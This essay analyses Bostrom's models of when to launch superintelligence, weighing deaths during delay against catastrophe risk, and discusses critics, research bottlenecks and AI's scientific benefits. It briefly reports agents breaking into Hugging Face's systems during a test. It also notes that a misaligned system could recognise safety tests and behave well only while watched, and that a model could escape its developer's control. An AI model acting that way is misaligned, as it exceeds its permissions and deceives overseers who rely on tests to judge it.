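Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one critics often make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. He replies to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying it is equally true that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only later.

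His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives people now alive an average of 40 more years. He then supposes that a superintelligence would develop treatments that kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, and would mostly die in accidents. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

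(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. This is the earlier marginal rule, with 40 years as the value of staying and 1,400 as the value of going on.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only one person in a hundred did, average remaining life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would drop to 25%.

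He also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader objected that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Allowing for such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk further, but nobody knows how to estimate by how much.

### How long to wait

A patient who postpones an operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it might die while waiting. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before launch, *p* the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces *p*. Suppose for simplicity that the years people spend waiting have no value compared with the long lives they hope for.

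In a short period of waiting, a fraction *m* of people die (per year), and a fraction 1 − *p* of those would have survived the launch. The loss is therefore *m*(1 − *p*). Safety research meanwhile improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch by *kp*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *kp* exceeds *m*(1 − *p*), so people should launch when the risk has fallen to

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

With 40 years of life left on average, *m* is 2.5%. If *k* is 20% and the risk starts at 50%, people should launch when the risk falls to 0.025/0.225, or about 11%. The risk after *t* years is 0.5*e*^(−0.2*t*), so it reaches that level after about 7.5 years.

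Bostrom's full rule counts the years spent waiting. This changes the threshold to (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *k*), where *n* is the death rate after a successful launch, and lengthens the wait in this example to only 7.7 years. The difference matters more when safety research achieves nothing. Under the simplified rule, launching is then worthwhile at any risk short of certain death, while under the full rule the limit is 97%, as before.

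Bostrom credits an earlier model by Binder (2021), which contains the same trade-off. Binder wanted to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so *m* in his model is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a bioweapon, causes human extinction. If that chance is 0.1% and the danger from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the danger falls to about 1%. Binder pointed out that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk. If it faced a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it would launch at a 9% risk under the same formula. Sharing a new safety technique could then backfire by making a launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too dangerous for humanity.

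The next table shows some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before Bostrom adds complications. The percentages along the top show how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year.

| Risk if launched now | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | none | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
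| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by redoing the calculation.)

Bostrom's model favours the longest delays when safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, the risk falls without a long wait, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. With no safety progress at all, the model favours launching immediately even at a 95% risk. Wanting to delay in that situation, as many people would, is hard to defend under a person-affecting view, because everyone concerned will die anyway.

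Bostrom's death rate is too high, which shortens his delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom uses 2.5% because he assumes that people who have 40 years left on average are equally likely to die in any year. Most of them will die in old age, so fewer would die during a short delay than he assumes. With *m* at 0.8%, the launch in the example above comes after about 13 years instead of 7.5, at a risk of just under 4%. The correct delay is slightly shorter than 13 years because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older.

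Getting the date somewhat wrong would matter less than the precise figures suggest. Another reader considered a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, for which the best delay is eight months and gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years would still give 1,008. Somebody who cared even a little about anything besides their own lifespan, such as future generations, might gladly accept that loss to reduce the risk from 20% to about 6%.

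### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom next stops weighting all future years of life equally and applies a *discount rate* of 3%, under which each year counts 3% less than the one before. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value, and people have less reason to hurry.

He also considers the possibility that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now, which is a reason to launch sooner. Finally, he allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, so an extra decade is presumably worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

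| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The middle column hardly changes, and Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually years rather than decades. The right-hand column shows the exception, where the risk is high and falls slowly. In that case, changing only the discount rate can lengthen the best delay from 14 years to longer than nearly everyone alive today will live.

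Even in the risk-averse version, people would launch when there was still a 21% chance that everyone would die, if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year. Only much faster safety research would lower this figure. If the risk fell by half each year, they would launch at about 4%.

### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

Safety researchers cannot yet study the systems that worry them most, because those systems have not been built. Bostrom expects research to speed up once AGI exists, since researchers could then test the actual system and use it as an assistant. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as they solve the easier problems.

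In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI is available, the rate jumps to 70% a year for under four months. It drops to 25% for the following year, then to 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause between reaching AGI and launching it is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%.

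Many of these pauses end exactly when a phase of fast research ends, so their length largely reflects how long Bostrom assumed that phase would last. He offers the phases as an illustration and has no measurements to support them.

If people could also choose how soon to reach AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years of slow research, reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would carry a 26% risk, instead of the 20% achieved with five more years. With his death rate of 2.5%, an average person has a 72% chance of living through the launch under the faster plan and 68% under the slower one. With the actual death rate of 0.8%, the chances are 73% under the faster plan and 76% under the slower one. The faster plan then no longer saves lives, though Bostrom's discounting and the better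 life he expects after launch still favour it.

The plan also depends on an AGI being harmless until somebody launches it. But in 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test. If a much more capable system can do damage during the pause, waiting is no longer safe. Gan accepts that safety research may become more productive later, as Bostrom expects, but points out that waiting for this leaves people less protected from the models that developers build and run in the meantime.

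Bostrom's last refinement lets people learn how dangerous the system is. They start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and they test the system again each time research removes another fifth of the risk. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. If AGI were available now, they would wait an average of 1.4 years to launch a system whose actual risk was 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose actual risk was 99%.

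Across eight scenarios, these tests raised the expected value of the outcome by 0.06% to 3.6%. The gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed weak and infrequent tests. In one scenario, people waited an average of three years instead of one and a half, and the risk at launch fell from 15% to 11.5%. In another, passing the tests allowed them to launch two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. The tests don't work if a misaligned system can recognise them and behave well until they are over, which is one of Kokotajlo's reasons for wanting a much longer hold.

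Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might lose patience before a pause became useful. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, and better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. One reader replied that most of these points describe pauses that fail and are not reasons to speed up.

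Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, while many of the pauses in his tables last more than a year. A developer acting alone could therefore complete only the first part of his plan, which is to move quickly.

### Counting the same deaths and reaching other conclusions

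The journalist Kelsey Piper set out the harms of delay in "The costs of caution" (2023). She was replying to a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses. Five million children die each year before the age of five, and hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty. The world has tens of thousands of leading medical researchers, and Piper thought AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of even better ones. She argued that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there is a good chance of getting it within years of developing AI that can do scientists' work.

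Piper nevertheless wanted developers to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer, but she considered the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high. Her essay shows that a person can take these deaths as seriously as Bostrom does and still favour delay, either because they think waiting would make AI much safer or because they care about more than the people alive now.

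The opposite conclusion appears in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay whose writer would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. Both judgments fit the arithmetic above. At the present death rate, a year's delay costs 0.8% of the people now alive, so it has to reduce the risk by roughly a percentage point to be worthwhile. A decade's delay would have to reduce it by about eight. (The essay puts the cost of a decade at nearly a billion lives, though current death rates imply about 620 million.)

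The writer favours acceleration mainly in the belief that the risk is already very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. On this view, halting AI would interrupt the process that makes it safe.

This is a good reason to expect that people will learn from using today's AI, and it counts against a pause that takes existing models away from them. It is a much weaker guide to superintelligence, because a catastrophe of the kind Bostrom models would leave nobody to study what went wrong and build the next version, as engineers do after an aircraft crash. The essay also cites how well current models behave, but the break-ins of 2026 have made that evidence less reassuring.

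### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the risk in his calculations could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. One reader thought this exposed a flaw in the argument. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years for each person now alive, more than the 40 they could expect without a launch. By the simplest calculation, people should accept this, yet almost everyone would consider it monstrous.

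The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is, if anything, worse than the first deal, because the 3% who survived that deal could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the calculation was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out diminishing returns to a longer life and how fairly the years are shared, though his later models address at least the first of these. He also suggested that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Another moral difference he suggested is that the deal would leave people with very unequal lives, which many find objectionable even when everyone had the same chance at the start.

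The reader was not satisfied, because launching despite a large risk is also optimal in the later models. In Bostrom's basic timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that raising average life expectancy is enough to justify a launch. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress may help defend a government that declines to ban AI, but it is a weaker defense for a developer, which would launch the system itself, knowing the odds.

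But the objection doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable. Governments approve vaccines that will kill a few people but save many more, and few people call that murder. The risk from a vaccine is tiny, nearly everyone is better off for taking it, and people can usually refuse.

### Whether the old may choose for the young

A heart patient can decide for himself whether to have an operation, but no individual could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. The developer would be deciding for everyone, including people who are in no hurry for it.

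Under the waiting rule, old and young people should want very different launch dates. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should want a launch after about four years, when the risk is 23%. A 20-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying in each of the next 20 years should want to wait almost 20 years, until the risk is 1%.

Bostrom's average of 7.5 years suits neither of them. It exposes the 20-year-old to an 11% risk of death. Waiting another 12 years would reduce that risk to 1%, but would add a 2.4% chance of dying in the meantime.

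Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He therefore argues that a society that prioritises its worst-off members should launch sooner than his averages imply.

Some people think the young deserve priority instead, because the old have already had their share of life. In one version of this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that adds little. Applying sufficiency to years of life in this way would lengthen the best delay considerably, because very long lives would count for less and a failed launch would deprive the young of the full life the old have already had.

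Bostrom rejects it because old age currently tends to bring pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people seem to value their remaining time highly. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would not go beyond a single month.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that a 75-year-old has had enough life, but it doesn't settle how much risk the 75-year-old may impose on a child. Bostrom also notes that grandparents might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. They may not, because many old people would refuse to risk a grandchild's life for a chance to extend their own, and Bostrom has no evidence about how common this is.

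Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects to the whole approach because it doesn't require people's consent. He describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save the passengers five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing them all, and any sane passenger would decline.

The example makes the benefit look trivial, but it would not be trivial to a dying person. A fairer version would put someone having a heart attack in the back seat, next to two healthy children. The driver might then have a reason to jump, but it would still matter a great deal who got to decide.

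In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a lifespan of 1,000 years. Nobody seems to have tested this, and people's answers might depend on their age and health. A majority vote would also not fully protect the minority, whichever side it was on.

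Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that he is analysing the consequences of each choice, as a doctor might for a patient, and not saying who should choose. He also warns that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of leaders may find it personally better to wait another few decades, and superintelligence may never arrive.

### Cures without superintelligence

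The patient in Bostrom's comparison has to choose between surgery and an early death, but some patients can take a drug that keeps them alive until the surgery is safer. If less capable AI could do the same for people alive now, it would make sense for them to wait much longer. Halving the death rate in the first example, from 2.5% to 1.25% a year, would extend the best delay from 7.5 years to almost 11, and the risk at launch would fall from 11% to 6%.

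Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old once AGI is available but before anyone launches it. If AGI already existed and the risk was 50%, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. At a lower discount rate it would be 14.9 years, and for a starting risk of 80%, about 34.

The expectation of cures might be enough to justify a delay. Bostrom says that if people became confident that within five years medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Most of them would still be alive, and their risk of dying during the wait would be no greater than the risk they now face in less than ten years.

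He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase, because the same AI could help people make bioweapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

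But clinical trials would slow down a superintelligence's treatments too, unless it found a way to prove them safe without testing them on people. And each disease that doctors learn to treat during a hold reduces the harm of holding a little longer, even without a single dramatic breakthrough.

One reader complained that Bostrom modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely medicine was to advance without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, and that AI might speed it up before becoming superintelligent. He took this as another reason to pause late, once AI is capable enough to help, rather than early. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for holding at expert level, but he would stay there for years and expects the cures to arrive during that time.

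## Whether the benefits of more capability shrink

Kokotajlo is willing to hold at expert-level AI partly because he expects it to bring many of the cures people are waiting for. Bostrom's case for going further is strong only if a superintelligence could save many people whom expert-level AI could not. They disagree about how the benefits of AI grow as capability rises, which matters because a developer that stops gives up much more if the benefits keep growing than if they level off early.

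### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that AI has "diminishing returns" may mean that each extra unit of computation produces less capability than the last, that each extra unit of capability brings less benefit, or that each extra benefit adds less to anyone's welfare, as a second house adds less than a first.

The return on computation can differ from the return on capability. A new model might cost ten times as much to train as the last one and do only slightly better on tests, which is a poor return on computation. But if that slight improvement let it design a fully effective malaria vaccine, the return on capability would be enormous. A chess program could improve greatly in a year without helping anyone much, because last year's program already beat every human player.

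In the inequality *b* > *pL* + *c*, the price of computation affects only the cost *c*. People's need for larger models depends on *b*, the benefit of the extra capability, so a developer may run out of money to build these models while people still badly need them.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the *marginal return* to something is what one more unit of it adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggested thinking about AI in the same way in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He asked how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

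Time is one limit on what more capability can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also run short. Particle physicists already have many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superintelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, institutional habits and the rules for clinical trials also slow progress, and the laws of physics limit what any system can do.

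A hypothetical drug shows how strict such limits can be. Suppose the drug takes ten years to develop, with 30% of that time spent on thinking and 70% on laboratory work and trials. AI that thinks twice as fast as people would save 1.5 years, AI that thinks ten times as fast would save 2.7, and AI that thinks instantly would save three. Development would still take seven years unless AI also shortened the laboratory work and trials. Without that, replacing the ten-times-faster AI with a superintelligence would save less than four more months.

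AI might well change the other 70%. Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it helps. As a rule, if a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to prove it. The COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Drugs against ageing are harder to test, since a trial of whether people live longer could take decades unless researchers find an early sign that predicts lifespan.

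Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues this for research in which physical experiments remain the slowest step. AI can compare all the earlier results with the competing hypotheses to design a better next experiment. If better selection raises the share of drug candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same seven years of testing yield three times as many drugs. More patients eventually get a treatment that works, although the first still waits seven years.

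Amodei estimates that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, though he calls this a guess. He thinks a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of the progress in the field, and that talented researchers could make them ten times as often. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that such discoveries could come sooner, but it is easier to see in hindsight which old observation was important.

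The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That is close to the expert level at which Kokotajlo would hold capability. Amodei also doubts that any AI could fit a century of biology into one year, because experiments take time and rarely work on the first attempt. If he is right about what such an AI could do and about these limits, most of the medical benefit he hopes for would arrive during a hold at expert level, and a superintelligence would add much less. Amodei does not draw this conclusion, and he wants developers to keep raising capability, but more slowly.

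### How much bottlenecks slow research

The economist Benjamin Jones formally models Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. All the tasks are necessary, so slow ones hold back the rest.

In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, but take over no new ones. Research becomes only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the third of the delay that machine tasks had caused makes it 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on hiring people for the remaining tasks makes it 1.5 times as fast again. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need physical equipment such as telescopes, even infinitely good AI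 makes research only 1.44 times as fast.

The result changes completely if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The next table uses Jones's formula to show how many times faster progress becomes in a field where machines start out doing half of the tasks.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
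| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

In the top row, better performance soon stops helping. But widening the range of tasks AI can do helps more and more, because each task it takes over removes a bottleneck. Once AI does nearly everything, further gains in performance become valuable again.

A developer in the top row might see that its last two models hardly sped up research, conclude that the benefits had levelled off, and stop too early because it looked only one step ahead. But reaching the bottom row doesn't necessarily require a superintelligence. Many of the tasks that hold research back are physical, and better laboratory robots, which Aguirre would count as tools, might take over some of them.

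The strength of the bottlenecks matters a great deal, but the evidence on it is indirect. Jones relies on an earlier estimate from hundreds of scientific fields, which used differences between researchers, not between machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. However, the model takes the list of tasks as given, and a discovery like CRISPR can make some slow tasks unnecessary.

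Even a small increase in productivity growth would eventually matter. If AI raised it from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be almost 50 times today's level instead of about 15 times. This is a reason to want AI that speeds up research a little, but people could wait some years for it and still get nearly all of the gain.

### What scientists report

The best evidence that bottlenecks already limit AI's benefits is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. Nearly half use AI every day. Those who save time save almost seven hours a week on average, and they spend most of it on more research. But AI had given many of them ideas faster than they could test them, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

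Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford University, told Hall that robots can do some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder to automate.

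A larger backlog is not necessarily bad, because a scientist with 50 ideas can test the best five. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. And they were describing 2026 models, so their answers are weak evidence about AI that could run the experiments itself.

Among the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Better AI could ease this bottleneck, because scientists would not have to check a more reliable model so often. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still constrained by tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at". The survey therefore gives some support to both sides, since the wait for laboratory results suggests that more intelligence would add little, while the time spent on checking suggests that it would add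 quite a lot.

A randomised trial found a similar pattern in fields that need no laboratory. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. If they don't, something other than data analysis must be limiting these researchers.

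### Mathematics and diagnosis

Almost every step of mathematical research can be done on a computer. If thinking takes 95% of the time needed to prove a theorem, making the thinking instant would make the work 20 times as fast, compared with about 1.4 times for the drug in the earlier example. More capable AI should therefore help mathematicians much more than biologists, as it did in 2026.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how quickly OpenAI's models progressed in mathematics. GPT-5, from 2025, contributed to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it did so partly by searching the literature, and experts had to correct its work. Later models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI also released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations,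 which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Weaker models had not produced these results, although the problems had been open to them too. Nor can computing power explain everything, given how little an average result required. (The Navier–Stokes proof was different, and involved up to 10,000 agents.)

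The benefits of more capability can come suddenly. If a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish it about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% at 90% reliability, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%, so the improvement from 90% to 99% is worth far more than the one before it or the one after it. But on a proof with 200 steps, a model that is 99% reliable succeeds only 13% of the time, and going to 99.9% raises this to 82%. The benefits therefore level off on any one task, but they keep growing overall as long as each improvement makes longer tasks possible and those tasks are worth doing.

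Mathematics is weaker evidence about how much people in general gain. A proof that fluid equations can break down doesn't improve an aircraft or cure a patient, though it may lead to something that does. Even in mathematics, a bottleneck appeared almost at once. DeBardeleben expects progress to become limited by formal checking, review and correction, and fitting the results into the rest of mathematics. Computers can do much of the checking, but people still need time to understand what the results mean.

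More capable AI can also help with the later stages of other sciences, because choosing an experiment and judging its results require reasoning. DeBardeleben accepts this objection but replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made.

Medical diagnosis is closer to what most people want from AI. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, the system Suleyman had promoted a year earlier. MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. (Suleyman's earlier figures were 85% for the system and at most about 20% for doctors.) On more typical emergency cases in the *Science* study, the system was right 80% of the time and the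 doctors 47%.

These results count against stopping at the level of an ordinary doctor, since AI at that level would miss most of the hard cases. They are weaker evidence against stopping at the level of top specialists, because such AI would match them in every field at once. They also suggest a limit to the benefits of better diagnosis, since a system that is right on 83% of the very hard cases leaves at most 17 percentage points for all future systems to gain. After that, patients need better treatments more than better diagnoses, and some mainly need access to a doctor.

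### Benefits that people have not used yet

Existing AI could probably do much more good than it does. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, found that scientists spend 28.6% of their research time gathering data, but that only about 12% of their sessions with Claude concern it. Much of data gathering is physical work that Claude can't do. Scientists who use ChatGPT also concentrate on a few tasks, with reading and writing accounting for more than half of the average scientist's research messages (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, *Science at the Frontier*, 2026). In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, only 40% regularly used coding agents in October 2026, twice the share in March. Many businesses have also been slow to adopt AI.

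People also have to learn what the models are good for. The physicist Matthew Schwartz found that academic scientists often feel let down by models that are solving famous problems elsewhere. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), he describes how he made more progress, without a new model, by letting Claude look for problems that suited it. Claude found links between exact calculations in physics and questions in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the first results were correct but uninteresting, and Schwartz needed experts in those fields to point him to questions that mattered.

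People could gain a great deal without more capable AI, but this doesn't by itself show that the next model is unnecessary, because they can keep learning to use existing AI whether or not a developer builds another. Suppose existing models could provide 100 units of benefit a year if everyone used them well, but people now get only 40. A new model could provide 120 if everyone used it well, and people would at first get 48. Raising use of the old model from 40% to 50% would add 10 units and releasing the new one would add 8, but doing both would add 20.

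The case for stopping is stronger if building the next model takes resources away from putting the current one to use. Chips that are training the next model can't serve customers, and engineers working on it can't help hospitals use the current one. Slow adoption would also delay the next model's benefits, while some of its dangers, such as the model escaping its developer's control, could arrive immediately. A society that needs five years to make good use of a model therefore loses less by waiting for the next one than a society that adopts models quickly.

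Whether a more capable model would help depends on why people are not using current ones. If hospitals lack money or training, or if regulators have not approved a system, a more capable model will not help much. But some people avoid AI because it makes mistakes or takes too much skill to use, and a better model may be what they need. Anthropic estimated that current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts, but in them most of the possible gain in these two fields requires more than current models can do.

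The unused benefits of existing AI are a better argument for a temporary pause than for a permanent stop. The value of existing AI would keep rising during a pause, for some years at least, as people learned to use it, so they would lose less while researchers worked on safety. The argument would weaken once people had learned to use the models well.

### Problems that intelligence may not solve

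*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, takes a more sceptical view of what a superintelligence could do. The writer replies to people who would accept more climate damage now in the hope that a superintelligence will later repair it.

One argument for doubting the benefits of more capability is that intelligence has many dimensions, so having more of it overall may not help with a particular problem. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees, for example, are good at very different things, and each has roughly the abilities it needs. A machine that was supreme in every dimension might be able to solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one. On this argument, it would also probably need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change could come too late. A more limited superintelligence would be easier to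 build, but it might lack the ability the problem requires.

The writer then argues that the largest human problems, such as poverty and climate change, persist partly because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest and must be persuaded to act differently. A solution has to work, be affordable and be morally acceptable to everyone, and perhaps no such solution exists. The writer concludes that the chance of a superintelligence solving these problems is too small to justify substantial risks.

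The doubts about whether such AI is near look much weaker now. The writer thought developers might need to copy the human brain to reach even human-level AI, and cited scholars who hesitated to call existing systems intelligent. But the point about coordination doesn't depend on how soon such AI arrives, and applies to expert-level AI as much as to a superintelligence.

The best reply is that new technology can make coordination unnecessary. Governments have struggled for decades to agree to burn less coal. If somebody invented a clean energy source much cheaper than coal, most countries would switch out of self-interest. More intelligence can't make people unselfish, but it can sometimes lead to solutions that selfish people would choose anyway.

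The sceptical argument also applies poorly to disease. People want a cure for Alzheimer's without needing a treaty, and Amodei notes that they have usually adopted new medicines more readily than nuclear power or supersonic flight. The people in Bostrom's calculation would mostly die of illness and old age, so the argument does not undermine much of his case. The marginal rule also does not require a superintelligence to be likely to succeed, as long as the possible benefit is very large and the risk is low.

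But this reply works only where an invention can remove the conflict. Children still die of diseases that doctors know how to treat, because their families are poor or live far from a clinic, and a better model would not necessarily reach them. An invention also cannot easily end a contest for power, since one side's gain is the other's loss. The race to build superintelligence is partly such a contest. If governments need an agreement to make that race safe, they have to reach it before superintelligence exists, with help only from people and existing AI.

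## How wealth and future generations change the acceptable risk

If more capable AI kept making people richer, each gain would probably matter less to them than the one before. But they would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so the richer they become, the less risk they should accept for further gains. How fast the acceptable risk falls depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering and on whether the calculation includes people who have not been born.

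### How long to run a dangerous source of growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research bottlenecks) imagines a planner who can run advanced AI for as long as seems worthwhile. Each year the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate *g*, and there is a probability *δ* that the AI kills everyone. When the planner stops it, the danger ends and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

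To compare growth with survival, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI adds *g* to consumption but carries a *δ* chance of losing something worth six times as much. The planner should therefore stop when

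value of a year of life = *g*/*δ*.

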